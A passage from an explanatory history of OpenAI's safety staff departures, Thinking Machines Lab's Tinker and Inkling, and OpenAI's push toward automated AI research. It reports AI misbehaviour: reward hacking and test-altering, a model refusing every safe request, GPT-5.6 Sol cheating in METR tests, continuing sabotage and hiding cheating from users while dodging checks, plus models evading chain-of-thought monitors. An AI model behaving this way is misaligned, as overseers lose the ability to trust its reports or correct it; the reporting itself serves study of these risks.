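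A possible reason for the lack of detail is that OpenAI had made departing employees sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares, which were often most of their pay. After this became public in May, the company said it was removing some of the harsher terms.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at OpenAI. He did not think the others had coordinated their departures, and described them as "just people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. Weng's team had more than 80 people a few months later, so OpenAI was losing people who worked on the safety of future systems while employing many more to work on the safety of the ones it was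 selling. This fits Leike's complaint about priorities, but it also fits OpenAI's claim to take the safety of its products seriously.

OpenAI moved Madry out of his safety role in July. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder and a coauthor of the rule-based rewards paper, left in August for Anthropic, a rival AI company. In October Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team, which studied how OpenAI and the wider world should prepare for AGI. According to Fortune (2024), Brundage said the company had increasingly limited what he could publish, and that warnings about AI sound like hype when they come from the industry.

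OpenAI promoted Weng to vice president of research and safety in August 2024. Three months later she announced that she was leaving and that her last day would be 15 November. She wrote that after nearly seven years she felt "ready to reset and explore something new". According to AINews' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*, she added that she was proud of everyone in Safety Systems and had "extremely high confidence" that the team would keep thriving. She did not say what she would do next, but later cofounded Thinking Machines Lab.

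Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, resigned the week after Weng left, and Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* mentioned her departure as part of a trend. Ngo said he had unanswered questions about the previous year, which made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would be good for the world in the long run. Weng gave no such reason, and Huxiu points out that she did not blame safety policy, management or commercial pressure. Her departure adds to the number of safety leaders OpenAI lost that year, but it is not evidence that she shared Leike's criticisms or Ngo's doubts.

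After Weng left, Johannes Heidecke, a coauthor of both papers, took over Safety Systems and ran it until July 2026, when he left too. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, then put the company's safety and research teams under a single leader. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen argued that this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product.

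### Weng's essay on reward hacking

On 28 November 2024, about two weeks after her last day, Weng (2024) published *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* on her blog. She writes that reward hacking happens because training environments are imperfect and it is fundamentally hard to specify exactly what a reward should measure. The model that learned to refuse every safe request is a good example.

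Weng thought the issue had become urgent because RLHF was now the standard way to train language models. She was particularly concerned about models that alter tests to pass coding tasks or echo users' views to win approval. She thought such behaviour was probably one of the main obstacles to letting AI work more independently.

Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* summarises the essay as covering cases where a model interferes with its environment and cases where it exploits the person or system grading it. A language model used as a grader can have its own weaknesses, which is also a concern for rule-based rewards. The essay also discusses whether a model that learns to cheat on one task becomes more likely to cheat on others.

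Weng had much less to report on solutions. She wrote that most earlier research was theoretical and aimed to define reward hacking or show that it exists. She called for more work on practical ways to reduce it, especially in RLHF and language models, and hoped to cover those methods in a separate post.

Reward hacking has since become harder to dismiss as accidental. Earlier models tended to find simple hacks by accident or take a long time to learn them. Newer models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose, sometimes in several steps, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*. This has happened both in development and in products with hundreds of millions of users.

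There is also more research on mitigation now. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey from April, sorts the methods by which of three causes of reward hacking they address: the reward reduces complicated human wishes to a simple score, strong optimisation magnifies any error in that score, and the model and its evaluator adapt to each other during training. Rule-based rewards mainly help with the first cause, because they check many specific features of an answer directly instead of relying on a reward model to learn the rules from examples. They do little to stop a model from finding answers that fool the grader. The survey still describes reward hacking as a structural weakness of this kind of training, and lists the supervision of autonomous agents among the open problems.

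## February 2025 to July 2026: Thinking Machines Lab and its departing founders

Mira Murati resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024, two months before Weng left, and announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Her five cofounders, all of whom had worked at OpenAI, were Weng, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Schulman had moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, reports that the lab had about 30 researchers by the time it was announced, 20 of them from OpenAI. One former OpenAI employee explained the lab's appeal by saying that people who liked research were "being forced to do product" at OpenAI.

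Murati wanted the lab to help people adapt AI to their own needs, to build a strong base for more capable models and to publish its research. *Thinking Machines*, a profile by the investor Lightspeed, also mentions a focus on collaboration between people and AI. Collaboration is a rather different goal from automating AI research, which Weng later returned to OpenAI to work on.

The lab raised about $2 billion before it had a product, in the largest seed round (a startup's first big round of funding) on record. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) put the lab's value at $10 billion before the investment. The new money brought that to $12 billion, the figure the lab confirmed in July 2025, according to Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s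 record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* gives the value before the investment as $8 billion, but the total would then be $10 billion, which doesn't match the lab's figure.

### Tinker

The lab released its first product, Tinker, on 1 October 2025. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model to do a particular job well. Crouse (2025) reported in *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product* that Tinker began as a free private beta and that the lab would start charging within weeks.

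Fine-tuning a large model is awkward because the model doesn't fit on one GPU. A team has to spread it over many machines, keep them synchronized and recover when one fails, often in the middle of a run. With Tinker, the lab handles this work. The user picks an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and writes an ordinary Python program that can run on a laptop. The program sends a batch of examples to the lab's servers, which run the model, calculate how to adjust it and apply the change. The program then determines the next step. The user controls the data, the scoring and the training method without managing any GPUs.

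Tinker also saves work by leaving the model's original weights alone. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on instead. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the fine-tuned model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. Several customers can train on the same hardware at once, since each needs only a separate add-on. The lab published experiments in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning, although an add-on this small has limited room for new material.

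Contrary Research describes some early results from Tinker. A Stanford group used RL on Tinker to raise a model's accuracy on chemistry problems from 15% to 50%, and a Princeton group's model reached 88.1% on a test of formal mathematical proofs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also used Tinker. These cases show that Tinker works, but not whether it works better than other ways of running the same training.

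### Inkling

In June 2026 Murati previewed "interaction models", which work with people in real time through voice and vision (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). In mid-July the lab released Inkling, its first open-weight model, which it wanted to use for the slower reasoning behind the interaction models.

Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), through a design called a mixture of experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains 256 small networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The six highest-scoring experts process the token, along with two more that process every token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores. This lets the model store a great deal while doing about 4% of the arithmetic it would need if it used every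 parameter, although all 975 billion must still be in memory. To handle inputs of up to a million tokens, five out of six attention layers (the parts that relate words to one another) relate each token only to nearby text.

Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then trained the model a small amount on answers from other open-weight models, including China's Kimi K2.5, and spent most of the remaining computing power on RL, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Each doubling of RL training added roughly the same number of points to its scores on reasoning tests, but the tenth doubling takes 512 times as much training as the first.

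The lab also taught Inkling to work within a budget by charging it for every token during RL. In simplified form, the reward is

R = score − c × tokens

where c is the price per token. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has a 60% chance of being right and a 10,000-token answer has a 90% chance, and a right answer scores 1. At a price of 0.00001, the long answer is worth more on average, 0.80 against 0.59. At ten times that price, the short one wins by 0.50 to −0.10. A message to the model set the effort level, so users can now choose it themselves. The pressure to save tokens had a side effect on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Inkling began to drop grammatical words from it. The lab says the reasoning was still comprehensible, but anyone who hopes to supervise AI by reading its reasoning would want to know how far this can go.

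For answers that are hard to check, the lab used two automatic graders. One marked each answer against a list of things a good answer should contain, a method similar to the rule-based rewards Weng had worked on at OpenAI. A model can get an undeserved high score from that grader by including every claim that might be on the list. The second grader therefore searched the web to check each factual claim and deducted points for false ones.

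Other training rewarded Inkling for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), or 75% if the penalty is 3 points. Inkling scored only 2.1 on AA Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers, compared with 6 for Kimi K2.6 and 40 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

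The table compares Inkling with two Chinese open-weight models and two of the strongest closed ones at the time, using the lab's figures.

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.6 | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions, text only) | 29.7% | 35.9% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 47.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software) | 54.3% | 58.6% | 62.1% | 80.0% | 64.6% |
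| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 63.8% | 71.3% | 82.7% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 79.8% | 76.0% | 73.3% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| FORTRESS (harmful requests refused) | 78.0% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 96.0% | 82.4% |
| FORTRESS (harmless lookalikes answered) | 95.9% | 97.2% | 90.0% | 55.1% | 98.1% |

Inkling was the best at following instructions but trailed all four other models on the first three tests. Some of the Terminal-Bench scores come from the other developers, who used their own harnesses, so small differences there don't mean much. The lab said Inkling was not the strongest model available and presented it as a good base for fine-tuning. The programmer Willison accepted that description and welcomed a new American competitor to China's open-weight models.

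Thinking Machines Lab claimed that Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards of any open-weight model it had compared on FORTRESS, but on harmful requests Inkling beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra by only 0.4 points. Built-in refusals also protect less in a model that anyone can retrain, so the lab tested versions with the refusals suppressed. The lab's model card, *Inkling-NVFP4*, concludes that Inkling adds no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The lab was still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affects safety.

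### A model that fine-tunes itself

At the launch, the lab showed a literal case of self-improvement, in which Inkling used Tinker to fine-tune itself to answer questions without the letter e. Inkling wrote a program that scored an answer 10 if it had no e and 0 otherwise. It then ran 96 training steps, tested the result and switched to the new version, all in about 27 minutes. The code suggests that Inkling first wrote answers while instructed to avoid the letter, then trained on the ones that passed.

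A round of self-training evidently needs very little human labour now. But this round did nothing to improve the next one and probably made it harder, since a model that cannot use the letter e cannot write "def", the word that begins most Python functions. The scoring rule would also have given full marks to an empty answer. The rule was good enough for a demonstration, but a model trained hard to score well might learn to give empty answers.

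Little is public about what Weng worked on at the lab. Lightspeed lists Murati as chief executive, Schulman as chief scientist and Zoph as chief technology officer, but Weng, Tulloch and Metz only as cofounders. Weng praised Tinker's design when it came out, and the lab's work on graders and refusals is close to what she had done at OpenAI, but neither fact establishes that she designed Tinker or led that work. Her July essay on harnesses better shows what she was thinking about by the end of her time there.

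### Four of six founders leave

Meta approached more than a dozen of the lab's researchers in the summer of 2025. It reportedly offered Tulloch $1.5 billion over several years. They all declined at first, according to Contrary Research, but Tulloch left for Meta in October.

On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that the lab had parted ways with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala would replace him as chief technology officer. Within an hour, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the lab's founding team. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quotes her as saying the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks".

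The two companies disagreed about why Zoph had left. Murati told her staff that the lab had fired him for "unethical conduct", a person with knowledge of the situation told The Information. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had informed Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, that she had fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that Murati was unhappy with Zoph's productivity and had discovered he was in a relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him. Zoph told the newspaper that the lab had fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company". According to The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, he said the lab had never cited performance or unethical conduct as the reason, and he called any suggestion otherwise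 false and defamatory.

Zoph has said that he contacted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as early as October 2025 about returning. Two days before the firing, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz reportedly asked Murati to give Zoph the final say on technical decisions. Both accounts support his claim that he was already leaving, but they don't establish why Murati fired him.

Money was probably part of the reason so many people left. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's staff, who said OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also mentioned frustration over the lab's unclear product plans, though these had become clearer by then. Kahn and Goldman add that young labs struggle to get enough chips, and that Zoph would report to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz to Zoph,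 rather than to OpenAI's head of research. Some of those who left may have wanted more product work, though the lab had attracted people who were tired of it.

By the summer the lab had dealt with some of these problems. In March Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a "significant investment" from Nvidia and a plan to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's computing systems, starting in early 2027. The lab also had its own model, Inkling. In late July Weng became the fourth founder to leave, citing her health, and soon returned to OpenAI.

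Of the six founders, only Murati and Schulman remained, and neither appears to have left by early December 2026. The lab kept releasing models. Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters, came out on 30 July and roughly matched Inkling at about a quarter of its size. On 5 November, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) presented the first model of a second generation. Customers could use it through Tinker immediately, but the lab held back the weights until outside testers had finished safety checks, and said it hoped to release them a week later. A smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini, followed on 20 November with open weights and can run on a single workstation, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*.

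The lab's valuation has also risen since the seed round, though not as far as it once hoped. In late 2025 it was discussing a valuation of $50 billion. By September 2026 the figure was at least $40 billion before the investment, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) put the amount under discussion at $5 billion to $6 billion. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a machine-written Chinese news item, says the lab formally opened a $5 billion round on 5 November. The lab does not seem to have announced that the round has closed.

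## April 2025 to July 2026: how OpenAI made automated research its main goal

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and added AI self-improvement to the dangerous capabilities it tracks most closely. The other two are biological and chemical weapons, and cybersecurity. By June 2026, building an AI system that could do AI research was the first of the company's three main goals. OpenAI was therefore trying to build something that it said could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

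OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separated self-improvement from a broader category called model autonomy because of the risk of "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", which might leave the company unable to spot new dangers in time or keep control of its models. The rest of the old category covered acting for long periods without human direction and resisting shutdown. OpenAI made these subjects for further research because it did not think it understood the threats well enough to track them the same way.

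### High and Critical

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with strict security, including tightly limited access, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits, which mainly make it harder to steal or tamper with. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model widely inside the company. The self-improvement entry has no such requirement, which is odd, since an AI research engineer would do most of its work inside the company. Another part of the framework partly fills this gap by proposing a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in any category.

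The Critical threshold is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, with AI research and development fully automated. OpenAI would consider it reached if an agent were better than human research scientists, or if a generation of progress, such as the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, took a fifth as long as it would have in 2024 and that pace held for several months. OpenAI gives the example of four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which it had not done when it published the framework.

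The speed test would detect the problem late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make 15 months of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, before it had to stop. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and treats the superhuman research agent as the leading one.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up is too permissive and notes that Anthropic used a twofold one. It also points out that OpenAI never defined a generation of improvement or explained how to compare one release with another. Without that definition, release dates can't show how close OpenAI is to the threshold. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out about eleven weeks apart in 2026, which is nearly twice OpenAI's 2024 pace only if the step between them counts as a generation.

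OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company's leaders appoint the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. The leaders then make the final decision, which OpenAI's board can reverse. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection, but it would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

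Early reactions to the High threshold were milder. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from April 2025, judged that the threshold was not too high and that models below it were not frightening in this respect.

OpenAI was still using these thresholds in July 2026. By May it had also written a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists self-improvement among the ways people might lose control of a model, and sorts models into three tiers. A model in the middle tier roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its chain of thought.

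OpenAI had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. The update was still only planned in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

### How OpenAI tested its models

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major release, reporting on the model's abilities and risks. The first card under the new framework covered the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI rated both below High in all three categories.

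By April 2026, when GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI was using four tests of self-improvement. In Monorepo-Bench, an agent had to reproduce a real change to OpenAI's own code, and its version had to pass hidden tests. MLE-Bench consisted of 30 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, in which the agent had to do well enough for at least a bronze medal.

The other two tests used problems from OpenAI's own research. One required models to find the causes of 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also included six tasks in which the model had to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without hints about what to look for. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4's, and it became less reliable as the problems got longer.

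OpenAI-Proof Q&A was much harder. Its 20 problems had each delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had affected large training runs. Each model got the code and experiment records and had to explain what had gone wrong. The best of the three models tested, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 5.8%.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 was not equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer and rated it below High. Three months later, the company dropped OpenAI-Proof Q&A after a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. The lowest scores in the April card were therefore partly due to flaws in the test. The debugging results still support the rating, but less strongly.

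OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from 9 July, also retired Monorepo-Bench because models were getting close to the maximum score. It kept the debugging test and added or revised four others:

- KernelGen 1P asks an agent to write a fast, correct kernel for OpenAI's own hardware.
- NanoGPT asks it to speed up the training of a small language model on one GPU.
- PostTrainBench Lite gives it five hours and one GPU to turn a partly trained open model into a more useful one.
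- MLE-Bench Revised has 72 machine learning problems, and ranks each solution against a set of strong solutions that AI produced with more computation.

The NanoGPT score is the fraction of the original training time that the agent saves:

score = (t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline

If training originally takes 60 minutes and the agent cuts it to 30, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 would mean training took no time. The best human solution scores 0.7238, so it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline.

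For PostTrainBench Lite, the score is

score = (S_trial − S_base) / (S_instruct − S_base)

where S_base is the original model's result on a test, S_trial is its result after the agent has trained it, and S_instruct is the result of a reference version that has already been trained to follow instructions. Suppose the original model gets 30% on a maths test and the reference version gets 70%. An agent that brings the original up to 50% has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. A language model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives any cheater a zero. The score cannot go above 1, so this test could not show by how much an agent had beaten the reference.

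GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three new models, did well at writing kernels. It was much better than GPT-5.5 at speeding up small training runs, though OpenAI noted that this is far from being able to plan and run the training of a leading model. On PostTrainBench Lite, it was better than GPT-5.5 at choosing training data and running experiments, but it often relied on a few familiar strategies. It also did better on the debugging test but solved only some of the difficult problems. OpenAI again concluded that none of its new models had reached High.

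With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI partly addressed the May critique's complaint about self-certification. The critique had noted that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 card with no outside evaluator. For Sol, OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR usually estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. But it detected so much cheating that it did not consider the result reliable. After looking at other tests and at incidents OpenAI had reported to it, METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement covered the Critical threshold, while OpenAI itself still decided whether Sol had reached High.

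The cheating also complicates the critique's proposal that OpenAI halt when an independent body measured a time horizon of two months. If a model cheats often enough, its time horizon depends heavily on how the evaluators treat the cheating. An independent body would at least have less reason than OpenAI to choose the treatment that gives a convenient result.

A more basic problem is that the High threshold concerns a model's effect on OpenAI's research staff, while the system cards report how models perform on separate tasks. An agent could be very bad at diagnosing a failed training run and still save every researcher several hours a day by writing code. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to compare how much research its staff completed with and without the agent.

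### The targets for 2026 and 2028

Two months after the framework came out, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that AI was already helping researchers develop better AI. He accepted that this was different from an AI system updating its own code without people, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025). His evidence was that some scientists had told OpenAI they were two or three times more productive with AI. People often misjudge their own productivity, and Altman was talking about scientists in general rather than AI researchers specifically.

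He also imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. For AI research, a decade in a year would be a tenfold speed-up. OpenAI's framework treats a fivefold speed-up as Critical if it lasts for several months.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a forecast for automated research during a livestream. The Information reported that he expected OpenAI to have systems that could do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced AI research by March 2028. The dates made it possible in principle to hold OpenAI to its forecast, but an intern's level is a loose standard because research interns differ a lot, and some of the good ones come up with their own projects.

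Pachocki gave more detail in a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the automated researcher would be OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years, bringing together several strands of its research. The intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. By 2028, OpenAI planned to have a system of many agents that could take on large, complex problems. Pachocki pictured what Heaven called "a whole research lab in a data center".

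Only a year earlier, he had typed all his code in the text editor Vim without even using autocomplete. Now, he said, AI could finish over a weekend an experiment that would once have taken him a week to code. He still did not trust it to design complex systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. That fits fairly well with the system cards, in which the models were most useful once somebody had decided what to build and how to tell whether it worked.

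OpenAI later announced that it had met the intern target, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*.

### Reasoning models, Codex and more computation

OpenAI's plan depends heavily on reasoning models, which it trains with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. During training, a model learns to try different approaches and recognize its mistakes. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training, which was one reason it could release better models more often.

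A reasoning model can also use more computation on a harder problem. It can think for longer, or the system can run several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses this kind of parallel computation.

The benefit of parallel attempts is easy to calculate in a simple case. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and n attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

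1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, ten attempts have an 89% chance of including a right answer, but something has to pick it out. Kernels suit this approach because a computer can quickly check whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs. A new idea for training large models might take weeks of expensive experiments to check, and testing ten ideas at once would cost ten times as much.

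Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets a model act on its reasoning by editing code and running experiments. A task that takes a person several days may involve hundreds of such steps, and errors add up. The table shows the chance of finishing a task if every step has to succeed and the agent cannot correct a mistake.

| Steps in the task | 99% reliable at each step | 99.9% reliable at each step |
|---|---|---|
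| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

These figures are too pessimistic, because real agents can go back and correct their mistakes. But they show why a small improvement in reliability, or in noticing errors, could turn an agent that handles short tasks into one that handles a few days' work. The same effect would also explain why GPT-5.5 did worse on longer debugging problems.

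OpenAI also trained its models to be more persistent, which an agent needs to be to keep working after an experiment fails. But OpenAI thought that this persistence, along with better instruction following, might explain why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests. Cheating to get a good result is a much worse fault in a researcher than giving up too early. In OpenAI's own tests of coding agents, GPT-5.6 was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, though it still did so rarely.

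By July 2026 OpenAI was spending heavily on this kind of work. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as the company spent on hiring researchers, according to The Information. OpenAI presumably found the agents useful if it was willing to spend that much on them. But spending measures how much researchers use the agents, and other constraints, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, could still hold up the research.

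The Information also described a competitive reason for the spending. Many researchers believe that the first lab to reach recursive self-improvement will speed up so much that the others will struggle to catch up.

### "Early signs" of self-improvement

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for US regulation of the most advanced AI. In it, the company says it sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems" and defines RSI as AI development that is "itself accelerated by AI". By that definition the claim is almost certainly true, because a coding assistant that saves an OpenAI engineer an hour a week would count.

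The statement does not include a measurement of the acceleration. The best public evidence at the time came from the tests in the system cards, which OpenAI had used in April to argue that GPT-5.5 was below High. The two positions are compatible, since AI can speed up research a little without being as useful as an engineer. In September, OpenAI published more direct figures on its researchers' use of agents.

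The proposal also called RSI "potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade", as quoted in *OpenAI offers a new policy blueprint*. OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to become the main institution for evaluating advanced models and measuring RSI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan would also write several state AI safety laws into federal law and then prevent states from setting their own rules. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a single set of rules, but outside measurement would address one of the main weaknesses of its own framework. The proposal also called for requiring AI companies, including OpenAI, to publicly track their progress toward RSI, and OpenAI repeated that call in September.

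Six days after the proposal came out, OpenAI gave its fullest explanation of why it wanted an automated researcher. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed building one as the first of the company's three main goals, ahead of speeding up the economy and giving everyone a personal AGI. They expected AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They also argued that alignment is a hard research problem, and that people would need AI working alongside them, testing ideas and finding mistakes, to make enough progress on it.

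Altman and Pachocki's target for March 2028 was softer than the earlier ones. They wrote that by then AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". Earlier, in March, the goal had been a fully automated researcher. They also wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep setting the direction. They wanted an international organisation that could help countries slow AI development when safety work fell behind. The wording may reflect a real commitment to human control, but it also makes the target easier to hit, because OpenAI did not specify what fraction would be significant.

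The argument about alignment works only if people can trust the research that AI produces. Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested this by giving the model AI safety research to do. It found no confirmed case of the model sabotaging the work on its own initiative. When the institute placed the model in the middle of a task where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, the model discussed the sabotage in its chain of thought but not in its messages to the user. The model sometimes recognised that it was in a test, so it might behave differently in real use.

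The institute also gave the model machine learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores, to see what it would do when it had a reason to cheat. The model often described its strategy as cheating in its private reasoning, then played this down or left it out of its summary for the user. A human researcher who read only the summary could easily have mistaken the result for real progress. In some cases the model took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 did to avoid checks that it expected.

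## Early July 2026: Weng's essay on AI systems that improve their own software

On 4 July 2026, about three weeks before she left Thinking Machines Lab, Weng published *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* on her blog. The essay reviews research on AI systems that improve an agent's harness, the software around the model. Weng expects recursive self-improvement to begin with AI getting better at improving harnesses. Good harnesses would then help AI do the research that leads to better models. She thinks it is unlikely to start with a model rewriting its own weights.

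There are practical reasons to expect that order. Training a large model takes a lot of hardware, and only the owner of a closed model can change its weights. A harness is ordinary code, so an agent can edit it, run tests and undo the change if results get worse. *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses* similarly says that for most software developers, training or fine-tuning a model is too expensive and changing the harness is much easier.

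But Weng doesn't expect the harness to stay this important. She thinks models may eventually absorb many of the improvements, as happened with prompt engineering. Better training made tricks of wording less important for getting good answers, though users still have to explain what they want. The connections to outside tools and information should remain in the harness. She also wrote that it is hard to forecast how much self-improvement will depend on harnesses. According to Latent Space, an AI newsletter, many people took the post as moving the idea of RSI from the weights to the harness, which is a bit stronger than what she wrote.

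### Three patterns in current harnesses

Weng calls one common pattern "workflow automation." The harness runs the model in a loop where it makes a plan, carries out a step, looks at the result and revises the plan until it reaches the goal. The model may also stop to ask the user what they meant. She cites Karpathy's autoresearch project as a clean example.

Another pattern is to use files as memory. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and the logs, error messages and code changes from a long project soon exceed that limit. So the harness saves them to files, and the agent searches for the parts it needs. Models already have to be good at handling files to write software, so this kind of memory improves as the models improve.

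The remaining pattern is to let an agent start other agents and background jobs. One subagent might test a hypothesis while another looks for a bug, and the main agent checks their logs, cancels failed runs and combines the results. Weng wants subagents to write their results to files, because anything kept only in a temporary conversation is easily lost. Files also let the main agent recover after an interruption.

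An agent with this kind of harness leaves a detailed record of what it tried and where it failed. Most of the self-improving systems in the essay depend on such records.

### From prompts to optimiser code

Weng describes a progression in what these systems change, from the wording of a prompt to the code of the optimiser itself. The examples below all come from her essay.

| What the system changes | Example | How it works |
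|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Promptbreeder | Varies a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. It also varies the instructions for making new versions. |
| Structured context | Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) | Keeps a list of lessons from earlier attempts and gives it to the model. |
| Workflow | AFlow | Searches over ways to arrange model calls and the code that connects them. |
| Harness code | Meta-Harness | Has a coding agent rewrite the program around a model. |
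| Optimiser code | Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) | Has a program rewrite the code it uses to improve other programs. |

Each step gives the system more freedom. In ACE, people designed all the rules. One component attempts tasks, another draws lessons from the results, and a third adds each lesson to a list as a separate item. The third component doesn't rewrite the whole list, because a model that repeatedly rewrites a long prompt tends to shorten it and lose details.

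Meta Context Engineering (MCE) searches for the rules too. It has a method s for managing context, which produces a context c, and solves two problems, one inside the other:

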